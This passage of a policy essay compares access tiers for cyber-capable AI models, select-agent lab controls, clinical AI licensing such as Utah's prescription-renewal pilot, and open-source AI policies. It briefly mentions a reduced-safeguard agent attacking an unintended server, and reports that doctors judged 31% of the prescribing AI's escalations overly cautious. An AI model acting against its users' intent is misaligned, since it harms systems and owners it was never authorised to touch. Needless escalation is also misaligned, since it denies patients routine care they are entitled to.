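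An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. For Red Team Access, which carries more dangerous privileges, Anthropic also looks at credentials and track record. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, or with recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company's in-house team must name its leader, prove that the company has a security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. The team must also show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

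Applicants for Specialized Access must also explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. Approval doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards either. This is sensible, since a penetration tester who has shown that they handle exploits responsibly hasn't shown that they can be trusted with information about pathogens.

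Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme so that it can look for misuse, and by default people can review the cases its automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for certain models can join without having their data retained, for work on their own systems. Anthropic therefore sees less of what they do with the reduced safeguards, though some may have good reasons for secrecy.

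Until October, Anthropic ran two separate programmes. An earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. Project Glasswing began in April and, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), gave a small group of organisations access to the Mythos models. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing to 150 Organizations in 15 Countries* reports 50 initial partners and about 150 more that joined in June. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the new tiers merge the two programmes.

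The merger changed the basis for trusting users as well as the number of users. In April, Anthropic chose which organisations got Mythos based on the importance of their software. Six months later, a freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid account could apply and might get an answer in two days. The bug hunter gets the same model as a professional attack team, with tighter safeguards.

### What laboratories must do to hold dangerous pathogens

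The United States has long made access to dual-use materials depend on which people and institutions are accountable for them. Laboratories need the federal government's permission to hold certain pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers each laboratory for particular agents.

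A registered institution must appoint a *responsible official* with the authority to enforce the rules there. The FBI checks that official, and each person who will have access, for legal disqualifications such as a serious criminal conviction. Government inspectors visit the laboratory, sometimes unannounced. The government can suspend or revoke a registration, and the institution can appeal.

The AI programmes have counterparts for most of these parts, but several are weaker.

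| Part of the scheme | Select Agent Program | OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institution | The government registers the laboratory | The company verifies the business; individuals may also apply for the lower tier |
| Responsible official | Every institution must have one | An administrator or authorised signatory applies; Anthropic asks for a company officer's approval when the customer wants to serve its own clients |
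| Individual risk assessment | The FBI checks each person with access | The company checks the applicant's ID; for Anthropic's two higher tiers, the employer states that it carries out background checks |
| Inspection | Government inspectors visit | The company monitors use remotely, with no routine visits |
| Withdrawal | The government can suspend or revoke, and the institution can appeal | The company can withdraw access at its own discretion; refused or removed customers may be able to reapply |

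The largest gap is probably in the assessment of individuals. In a laboratory, the government itself vets everyone who can open the freezer. An AI company may approve an organisation and leave its administrators to choose the users. In its higher tiers, Anthropic limits those choices to members of the team named in the application, but it relies on the employer for background checks.

AI companies have an advantage over laboratory inspectors. They can cut off a customer's access remotely and, unless the customer is exempt from data retention, review the customer's prompts and the model's responses. Inspectors see a laboratory only when they visit, and they can miss a lot. In 2007 the CDC suspended Texas A&M University's work with select agents after a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, discovered that the university hadn't reported a researcher's infection with *Brucella* bacteria.

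The Select Agent Program also has the force of law. A laboratory that the government turns down can't legally obtain the same pathogen from another supplier, whereas someone whom OpenAI turns down can try Anthropic the next day. Unlike the CDC, which doesn't sell anthrax, OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from the customers they approve. This gives them a reason to be lenient, although they would have strong reason to regret it if an approved customer carried out a widely reported attack.

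### People whom an identity check can't reach

Verifying identity deters only people who can be punished. An intruder who works for a hostile government loses little if OpenAI later identifies them, and may apply through a front company. Other criminals won't apply at all. When OpenAI launched its programme, it predicted that many providers would soon offer models with strong hacking abilities, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use.

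So the check probably works better by screening people out than by threatening them with liability. An honest tester can gather the documents in an afternoon, while a criminal has to forge a business history or recruit a real business, and each step costs money and may leave evidence. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. If the excluded regions include countries whose police wouldn't cooperate, the restriction keeps out some people OpenAI could never pursue, but it also shuts out honest defenders who live there.

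OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes part of the objection, acknowledging that the checks won't stop all misuse. It claims only that they "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm" when combined with the company's other safeguards. OpenAI's more forceful reply is that attackers are getting capable AI anyway, so withholding it from defenders would leave them exposed.

That reply is a good argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for checking who they are. The more easily a criminal can get an equally capable model elsewhere, the less harm the check prevents, while honest users still have to go through it. Verification is most useful while the restricted models are clearly better than the alternatives, so a company that relies on it should keep comparing the two.

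### Controls inside the customer's organisation

Kale (2026) objects in *The waitlist is not the control* that "vendor admission is not enterprise readiness". A bank can pass an AI company's review and then give the model to an employee who has never run a penetration test, or let an agent run unsupervised on its network.

Anthropic enforces some controls through its own software. In its developer console, a group of users gets no access until its settings meet the programme's requirements. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its groups lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic asks organisations to state that other controls, such as background checks and company-controlled devices, are in place. On the Team plan, meant for smaller organisations, Defense Access applies to every user, so a company that qualifies because of its security specialist could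 also give access to its accountant.

Daybreak is off by default, and OpenAI lets the customer's administrators choose who can use it. OpenAI also leaves much of the agent's supervision to them. In its August announcement, it strongly encouraged customers of Codex, its programming agent, to stop giving the agent full access and to use an automatic reviewer that can block destructive actions. It also recommended keeping security agents away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. This is advice for most members, but OpenAI imposes further security requirements on organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber.

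The same announcement warned that models with reduced safeguards carry risks "from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means the model pursues something its user never intended. An identity check can reduce misuse by keeping out some customers with bad intentions, but it can't stop a legitimate customer's agent from attacking the wrong server. Someone at the customer's organisation has to notice that. The contract gives the organisation a financial reason to watch, but the tester running the agent may never have read it.

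Supervision is harder still to judge when approved companies use the models for their own clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that includes Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. The partner keeps control of the model, and safeguards such as logging and human oversight vary with the job. Anthropic has a similar but stricter arrangement. It approves each service separately, and in a managed service the client receives only finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed. Under both arrangements, a hospital without a security team can benefit from a restricted model operated by an experienced firm. But the AI company depends on the partner to make sure that the person ordering an attack on a network has the right to do so.

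The companies reply that they combine identity checks with monitoring, limits on use and the power to withdraw access, so no single check has to be perfect. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how well the combination works. Neither Anthropic's guide nor OpenAI's help pages give the number of people who applied, were refused or lost access for misuse. The most useful figure would be how often verified users misuse the models compared with unverified ones. In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but those figures were planned totals, not counts of approvals. OpenAI has also admitted that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Blue members and ask them to reapply, though it didn't say how many.

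## The view that the AI system should be licensed instead: clinical care

Software maintainers and AI companies decide what an AI tool may do by looking at the person responsible for it. Hospitals, by contrast, have long decided how much freedom to give a trainee doctor based mainly on what she has shown she can do. Her supervisor only has to be qualified. Some doctors and policy researchers want to treat AI systems the way hospitals treat trainees.

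### How a trainee doctor earns independence

After medical school, an American doctor spends at least three years as a resident, treating patients under an attending physician, a fully qualified doctor who remains accountable for the patients' care. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which sets the rules for this training, distinguishes several levels of supervision. The attending is usually in the room under direct supervision, is elsewhere but available to help under indirect supervision, and reviews the resident's work afterwards under oversight. First-year residents start under direct supervision.

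Residents gain independence one task at a time. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced the term *entrustable professional activities* for tasks that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is ready. For example, a second-year resident might admit patients with pneumonia on her own but still need an attending beside her to put in a chest drain.

The tier therefore belongs to the resident. An attending with five years' experience and one with twenty-five can both supervise her, and officially she may do the same things under either, though in practice a confident supervisor may well let her do more. At Ghostty, by contrast, the tier belongs to the sponsor.

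### A licence for the AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (JAMA Internal Medicine, November 2025), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical software as a device. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, the four argue that this works best when one manufacturer makes a tool for one narrow job, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative AI system can do many jobs. One company may have built the underlying model, another adapted it and a third added plug-ins, and it's unclear which of them is accountable to the regulator.

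Under the proposal, an AI system would first have to pass tests in each skill its developer wanted to offer, much as doctors sit national board exams. It would then do a "residency", a supervised pilot at an accredited health system. The licence would specify which functions the AI may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. For instance, it might let the AI read adults' chest X-rays on its own but only suggest readings of children's.

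Each hospital would then decide which of the licensed functions to allow on its own wards, as it does with a surgeon's privileges, and could withdraw a function if its local results were poor. The AI would retake an updated set of tests every year. A licensing board could put it on probation, demand a fix or revoke its licence. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel argued for a similar approach in JAMA in May 2026.

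While the AI held a restricted licence or did riskier work, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for its mistakes. The developer would become liable when the AI worked more independently on lower-risk tasks. This makes sense because a doctor can stop a bad X-ray reading only if they review it. The arrangement would also give the developer a reason not to ask for more autonomy for the AI too early.

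The difficult cases lie in between. A radiologist who approves 200 AI readings in a morning is formally in control, so she would be liable for errors she had no realistic chance of finding. If liability moves to the developer only when the licence changes, she could be left in that position for years.

The comparison with a resident is also imperfect. A developer can replace an AI model days after it passes a test, whereas a doctor who passes her exams is still the same doctor. With annual testing, hospitals could use an untested version for months. Other researchers would therefore make an agent's authority lapse when its safety evidence no longer applies. A fault in a licensed AI system could also recur in every hospital that used it, while a resident's mistakes affect only her own patients.

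In some ways an AI is easier to license than a person. A developer can test a new version on last year's cases before releasing it, while a surgeon can't repeat last year's operations to prove she is still competent. A widely used system would also build up a record on common tasks much faster than any doctor could.

### The Cicero Institute's model law

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, turns the idea into a draft law that any American state could adopt. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators, posted a version of the same text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a draft for its members to debate.

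A licence would have a class and an autonomy level. Class A covers AI services that diagnose or treat patients without relying on FDA approval, Class B covers those that do rely on it, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis. Level L0 is for systems that don't need a licence but whose operators want one, for example to get paid by insurers. An L1 system advises on critical or urgent conditions. An L2 system acts under a human clinician who can intervene, and an L3 system acts without a human supervising each case.

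To move from L2 to L3, the company must submit data showing that its AI performs at least as well as "human benchmarks". How strict this requirement is depends on which humans the AI is compared with. An AI might match a tired doctor clearing a queue of refill requests and still do worse than a doctor who reads each patient's notes.

New licences would be provisional for two years, although a company with strong results could apply to shorten this. During that time, the state could limit the number of patients, the region or the conditions treated, and could require a doctor to confirm a set number of decisions. Patients with severe or terminal illnesses could use the AI despite any limits on numbers or location if a doctor referred them. Cicero presents this exception as a right to try. Some of the sickest patients could therefore be among the first to use an unproven system, whereas a hospital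 would normally start a new resident on simpler cases.

The draft pushes regulators towards approval in other ways too. If the state misses its decision deadline, a company that has sworn it meets the minimum requirements automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days. A new rule restricting what licensed AI may do would need written findings from the regulator and the votes of six of the nine members of an advisory board. Cicero wants to stop doctors from using safety rules to protect their incomes, but an understaffed agency missing a deadline is not evidence that an AI is safe.

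The draft also treats liability differently from Bressman's proposal. Companies would need insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover. But the law would limit damages for losses such as pain and suffering during the provisional period, when systems are least proven, so patients harmed in that period could recover less.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began letting Doctronic's AI system handle prescription renewals. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, both sides had signed in October 2025. The office can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI.

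The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190, most of them for chronic conditions. It is not allowed to start or change a treatment, or to renew controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If it approves the renewal, it sends it to the pharmacy marked as coming from an AI.

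The AI has to pass the request to a doctor licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer dose, the information conflicts, or the case is complicated. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
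| **Two** | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| **Three** | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The AI earns autonomy much as a medical resident does. The doctors who review its work need only a Utah licence. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. The state later wrote that the AI must show "consistent safety" before it advances to the next stage.

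The number of patients is also small for finding rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error with one patient in a thousand, and the reviewing doctors noticed every error, they would still have a 78% chance of seeing none among the first 250 patients and a 29% chance of seeing none among all 1,250. A clean record in phase one would usefully show that the AI doesn't make such errors frequently, but it would fall well short of showing that the AI is as safe as a doctor.

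Phase two may be looser than the table suggests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase. At that rate, doctors would review about 100 patients' renewals instead of 1,000, though the office can change the plan in writing.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Under the agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring and running its system, and injured patients can still sue. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the state offices involved. In return, the state's licensing division won't take action against the company for letting an AI authorise renewals, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement.

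The division also won't discipline doctors who have no contact with the patient and whose only role is to be the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. These doctors may have checked nothing and don't risk their licence if a renewal is wrong, although having their name on the prescription makes them look like sponsors. The doctor who originally prescribed the drug may not even know that the AI has renewed the prescription (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

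Doctronic's terms of service complicated the question further by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state argued in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement, and asked it to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals in the pilot. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had criticised the contract as unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated terms to clarify liability among the pilot's changes.

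### The first results

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97%. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious.

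These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate the AI's performance. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent review. The standard was also generous, because a renewal counted as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. And the reviewers judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a recent fall or a new pregnancy, a reviewer lacking the same information might have wrongly agreed with its decision.

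After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy rated the risk in cases where doctors and the AI disagreed as minor to moderate at most, according to its page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

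The pilot was still in phase one in August, seven months after it began. The agreement ran for 12 months from signing and could be extended once, by up to a year. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described further pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and named two large health systems that had signed on, Intermountain and University of Utah Health.

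### The doctors' objection and the state's reply

After the launch, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, responded that AI used without physicians' input poses serious risks to patients and doctors. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, later urged Utah's medical board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

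The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) went further, recommending in an April letter that the pilot be suspended immediately. The letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, complained that the board had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. The signers argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor has to consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

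The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Physician approval is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's worry about what happens when doctors no longer approve every renewal, which is the purpose of the pilot.

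The state made its better argument in its May memo, which compared the AI with the care patients actually get. Doctors in busy practices often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. By one estimate, 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so without an AI renewal some patients may get no medicine.

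But the same memo concedes that a patient's full medical record matters most in chronic illness, because kidney function or blood pressure may have changed since the last visit. Surescripts can show that a patient collected their tablets, but not how the tablets are affecting their kidneys. The office decided to encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records or have a free video visit, reasoning that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a record would matter most. Yet it also proposed changing that list by removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring laboratory results for chlorthalidone, a common blood-pressure drug, and for some blood thinners.

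Reviewing the list drug by drug resembles clinical privileging, and is probably a better response to the board's concern than suspending the pilot or trusting the AI with the whole list. Medical regulators are still some way from agreeing on anything broader. At the board's June meeting, the national Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance treats AI as a tool that assists a clinician, and that it had written none for AI acting on its own (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Bressman, who favours licensing, told Perrone that Utah had already crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license" (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants the AI to meet standards like those for doctors first.

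### What happened when nurse practitioners lost their supervisors

Some American states have dropped the requirement for a supervising doctor, though for nurse practitioners instead of AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with graduate training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Other states still require a physician to supervise them or sign an agreement with them. Because states changed their laws at different times, researchers can compare patient outcomes in states that changed the rule with outcomes over the same years in states that didn't.

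Traczynski and Udalova (2018) used this method in *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*. After states granted nurse practitioners independence, people had more routine check-ups and the quality of their care improved. Patients with conditions that good primary care can control also visited emergency rooms less often. Alexander and Schnell (2019), in *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, studied laws from 1990 to 2014 that let nurse practitioners prescribe without a doctor's oversight. People reported better mental health, and deaths related to mental illness, including suicides, fell. The improvements were concentrated in places with too few psychiatrists.

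These studies are strong evidence about the laws but weaker evidence about supervision itself. Independence let more patients get care, and that benefit could have outweighed some extra mistakes. Supervision was also often light. A doctor in another town might have reviewed a sample of charts, so the states may have given up very little when they dropped the requirement.

*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compares nurse practitioners with doctors in 44 emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, where nurse practitioners could treat patients without a doctor's supervision. Which of the two a patient saw depended partly on who happened to be on duty, which made the two groups of patients comparable. The nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days. Even so, a randomly chosen nurse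 practitioner would do better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time.

Dropping a supervision requirement can be worthwhile when the supervisor does little and patients would otherwise go without care. This is close to the state's case for Doctronic. Dropping it is riskier in emergency medicine, where the work is more complicated. The wide overlap between the two professions also suggests that an individual's results are a better guide than their title. But the states gave independence to people who had trained for years and could lose their licences, so these studies can't show that an AI is ready for the same freedom.

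### When the supervisor's skill still matters

The choice of supervisor matters more when the supervisor sees more of the AI's work. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 prescription renewals, and one doctor notices 30% of the mistakes in the renewals they review while another notices 60%. If they review every renewal in advance, the first doctor stops 30 mistakes and the second stops 60. If they review only a tenth of the renewals afterward, as in Utah's third phase, the first finds about three mistakes and the second about six, and the patients may already have taken the drugs.

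While an AI is on probation, a hospital has good reason to choose the AI's reviewers carefully, and perhaps to give the AI more autonomy under better reviewers. Once the AI works mostly alone, a better reviewer can't make up for a bad system. Its autonomy should depend on its own record, provided that the task is narrow, there are many cases, and the developer hasn't changed the model since it earned that record.

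The record must also include failures, which are hard to track for renewals. A drug that slowly damages someone's kidneys may put them in hospital months later, and the hospital may never tell Doctronic. The agreement requires the company to report only harm that it "becomes aware" of. Linking the pilot's data to hospital records would probably reveal more about the AI's safety than another thousand reviews by the company's doctors.

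Skilled doctors are still needed for the cases the AI passes on. More than a quarter of Doctronic's requests went to a doctor, namely those in which a laboratory result is missing or something has changed. The AI has no record of deciding such cases alone, so a hospital still has to check whether the doctor who receives them knows enough about the drug.

Licensing the AI still requires trust in a sponsor. Cicero's licence would belong to the company operating the system, and Utah made its agreement with a company, Doctronic. The company chooses when to update the model, gathers the safety data and decides how quickly to report a problem, so a regulator that gives the AI autonomy must also judge the company.

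## The view that tiers protect insiders

Some critics suspect that sponsor tiers keep current insiders ahead. They point to three ways this could happen even if everyone means well. People with better tools produce more work, and so earn more trust. People who already hold privileges decide who else may have them. And AI tools can use up the small, easy jobs that newcomers once relied on to build a record.

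### How a head start grows

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally able and work the same hours on a software project. Each would get 10 changes accepted per quarter without an AI agent, 20 with one, and 30 with an agent that may merge small changes before anyone reviews them. The project allows an agent after 20 accepted changes and early merging after 60. But a maintainer who met Ana at a conference lets her use an agent from the first day.

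| Accepted changes by the end of quarter | Ana | Ben, if everyone who meets the standard qualifies | Ben, if only the more productive half of contributors can qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 120 | 90 | 50 |
| 6 | 150 | 120 | 60 |

If everyone who meets the standard qualifies, Ana's lead grows to 30 changes and then stops, because Ben eventually gets the same tools. If only the more productive half can qualify, Ben never does, and after six quarters Ana is 90 changes ahead, with her lead growing by another 20 every quarter. Someone who saw only the totals would think she was two and a half times as good as Ben.

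A head start becomes permanent only when people compete for the privileges, for example because places are limited or the standard rises with the leaders' output. The project would also be less misled if it compared the share of each person's changes that later needed repair. If Ana and Ben are equally careful, that share should be about the same for both, however many changes they make.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect in a project that grants AI privileges by tier. The closest evidence is mixed, and comes from AI tools that projects didn't ration by tier. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, used GitHub's own records of who used Copilot, an AI programming assistant, in 2021 and 2022. Compared with similar projects that didn't use it, projects with Copilot had 5.9% more code contributions, and the increase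 was larger for core developers than for occasional ones. Code also took 8% longer to integrate, and occasional developers fared worse on this measure, probably because they knew the project less well and their changes needed more discussion. AI seems to have favoured insiders somewhat even without tiers.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) reports the opposite pattern, with core contributors doing less and everyone else doing more after projects began using Copilot. But the paper defines core contributors as the busiest quarter before adoption, and people selected for being unusually busy tend to slow down anyway. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), the average share of a project's contributors who were active rose from 78.9% to 86.8% after the project adopted AI, though not consistently across groups of projects. Reviewing remained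 concentrated among a few people, which matters to the critics because reviewers are usually the ones who decide whom to trust.

Acceptance rates look even less like favouritism. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from existing contributors, who had already written some of a project's code, with those from outsiders, who hadn't. When people worked without AI, the half of existing contributors who had written the most code had 89.7% of their requests accepted, compared with 78.4% for outsiders. When people used AI, outsiders had the higher rate, at 84.8%, compared with about 73% for existing contributors.

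But many of these "outsiders" were probably not strangers. Nearly 87% of their accepted AI-assisted changes went in without a comment or review from another person, after about four hours on average. Maintainers rarely treat strangers that way. Some of the outsiders may have been new employees of the company behind the project, or people who already had permission to merge. Gao and colleagues suggest instead that the changes were mostly easy.

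### Insiders choosing the next insiders

Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, studied 209 AI policies and found 17 that explicitly distinguish new from regular contributors. Five projects, including Ghostty and the data-processing library Polars, exempt trusted people from rules that apply to everyone else. Robles and German chose the policies for variety, so these counts don't show how common such rules are.

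The critics worry at least as much about unwritten discretion. Apache's committees have this discretion when they grant commit rights, and maintainers elsewhere have it too. LLVM, a project that makes components for compilers (programs that turn source code into something a computer can run), has no special AI tier for insiders. Its maintainers still decide which contributions are worth the time to review, and they acknowledge in the project's policy that the relevant factors are "impossible to weigh objectively".

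There is good reason to let maintainers decide whom to admit, since they know the code and will have to live with the result. But their incentives make them too strict, even if they are fair-minded. Suppose a bad newcomer takes up ten hours of one maintainer's time, and a good one eventually saves ten maintainers ten hours each. A maintainer who thinks only of her own time would want at least an even chance that the newcomer is good, but the project as a whole would gain from admitting anyone with more than a one-in-eleven chance. Newcomers the maintainer already knows seem less risky, so this caution most hurts people without contacts.

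### Losing the tasks that newcomers learn on

Many projects label easy problems "good first issue" to give newcomers somewhere to start. An insider with an AI agent could solve dozens of them in an afternoon, and so could a newcomer who wants to build a track record quickly.

LLVM therefore forbids everyone, including its veterans, to use AI on these tasks. They are usually not urgent, and the project keeps them as learning opportunities, so the ban protects newcomers from people who could do the tasks faster. Timm Baeder, the developer who wrote the rule into the policy in December 2025, wrote in *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* that using AI to fix them "makes no sense". According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*, an early draft of LLVM's AI policy would have limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, but its drafter moved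 away from that version after hearing from the community. That limit would have protected reviewers from newcomers.

Robles and German found six projects, including LLVM and Firefox, that protect beginner tasks. They also discuss the programming language Zig, which bans AI contributions altogether. The project argues that reviewing someone's first change is an investment in a future colleague and can be worthwhile even if the code is weak. If an AI wrote the change, the reviewer spends the same amount of time, but the newcomer may learn little from the review.

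Some evidence supports that worry. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a randomised study of developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, in which those who had AI help later scored lower on comprehension and debugging. So a rule that keeps newcomers from using AI on their first tasks may be good for them, even though it slows them down. Letting insiders use AI on those same tasks is harder to justify.

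Beginner tasks have become scarcer. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) followed 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025. From January 2024, the share of issues with a beginner label fell from 0.91% to 0.63%. Newcomers consistently sent changes for about 27% of the labelled tasks, but the share of those changes that projects accepted fell from 61.9% in the second year to 42.2% in the fourth.

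The evidence that AI, let alone tiering, caused the decline is weak. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, and newcomers' descriptions of their changes grew longer by more than half. But 21 of the 30 projects that used beginner labels showed no clear trend in how often they used them, and Hoshikawa and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. They also counted experienced programmers as newcomers if they were new to a project. Some of the fourth year's changes were still open when they collected their data, and if projects accepted all of them, that year's rate would be 52.8%.

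These studies don't follow newcomers to see who stays. There is better evidence on that from Wikipedia, though it predates the current AI tools. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, published in 2013, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues investigated why the number of active editors had been falling since 2007. Newcomers were about as likely as before to edit in good faith, but established editors rejected more of their work, partly with semi-automatic tools for undoing bad edits. Newcomers whose early edits were rejected were less likely to stay. Critics predict something similar for software, although Wikipedia's editors were using the tools to cope with a large amount of vandalism.

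### The US government's approved customers

A newcomer rejected by an open source project can at least see who made the decision, while the US government's recent role in access to AI models has been much less visible.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for vetting the most advanced AI models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was officially voluntary. The same month, Anthropic took its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20, whom OpenAI didn't name. Hours later Anthropic announced that the government would let it offer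 Mythos 5 again, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default" and expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were also deciding who could use future models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' AI releases.

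The executive order also created a category of "trusted partners", companies that can use advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but reports widespread uncertainty about the programme outside the administration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out in October that the status had no established criteria, so nobody could properly assess a company's eligibility.

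The administration had finished its framework for reviewing models by 1 August, but previewed it only to selected technology companies. This mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House still hadn't done so on 10 September. By then federal agencies also faced a lawsuit, covered in Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

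None of these reports establishes that officials favoured their friends, but outsiders have no way to rule it out. A small security firm that isn't on the list can't tell whether it needs to improve its security or make more contacts to get on it, while its larger competitors may already be testing their products against the next model.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for partners and base them on what a company does, so that an electricity grid operator could apply because it runs a grid. The government may have good reasons to keep its tests of hacking ability secret, because a published threshold could help a developer stay just below it, but that doesn't justify keeping the criteria for partners secret.

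### What economists have found about occupational licences

Researchers have much better measurements of how occupational licences affect entry, prices and quality. Many American occupations require a state licence, and members of the occupation often sit on the board that grants it.

Because states license different occupations, economists can compare the same job with and without a licence. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimated that licensing an occupation raises its wages by about 15% and reduces the number of people working in it by about 29%. Customers valued the licensed work more, but only enough to make up for about 80% of the higher prices. Overall, workers and customers lost about 12% of the value they would otherwise have gained from the occupation. These estimates apply only to occupations that some states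 license and others don't, which excludes surgery.

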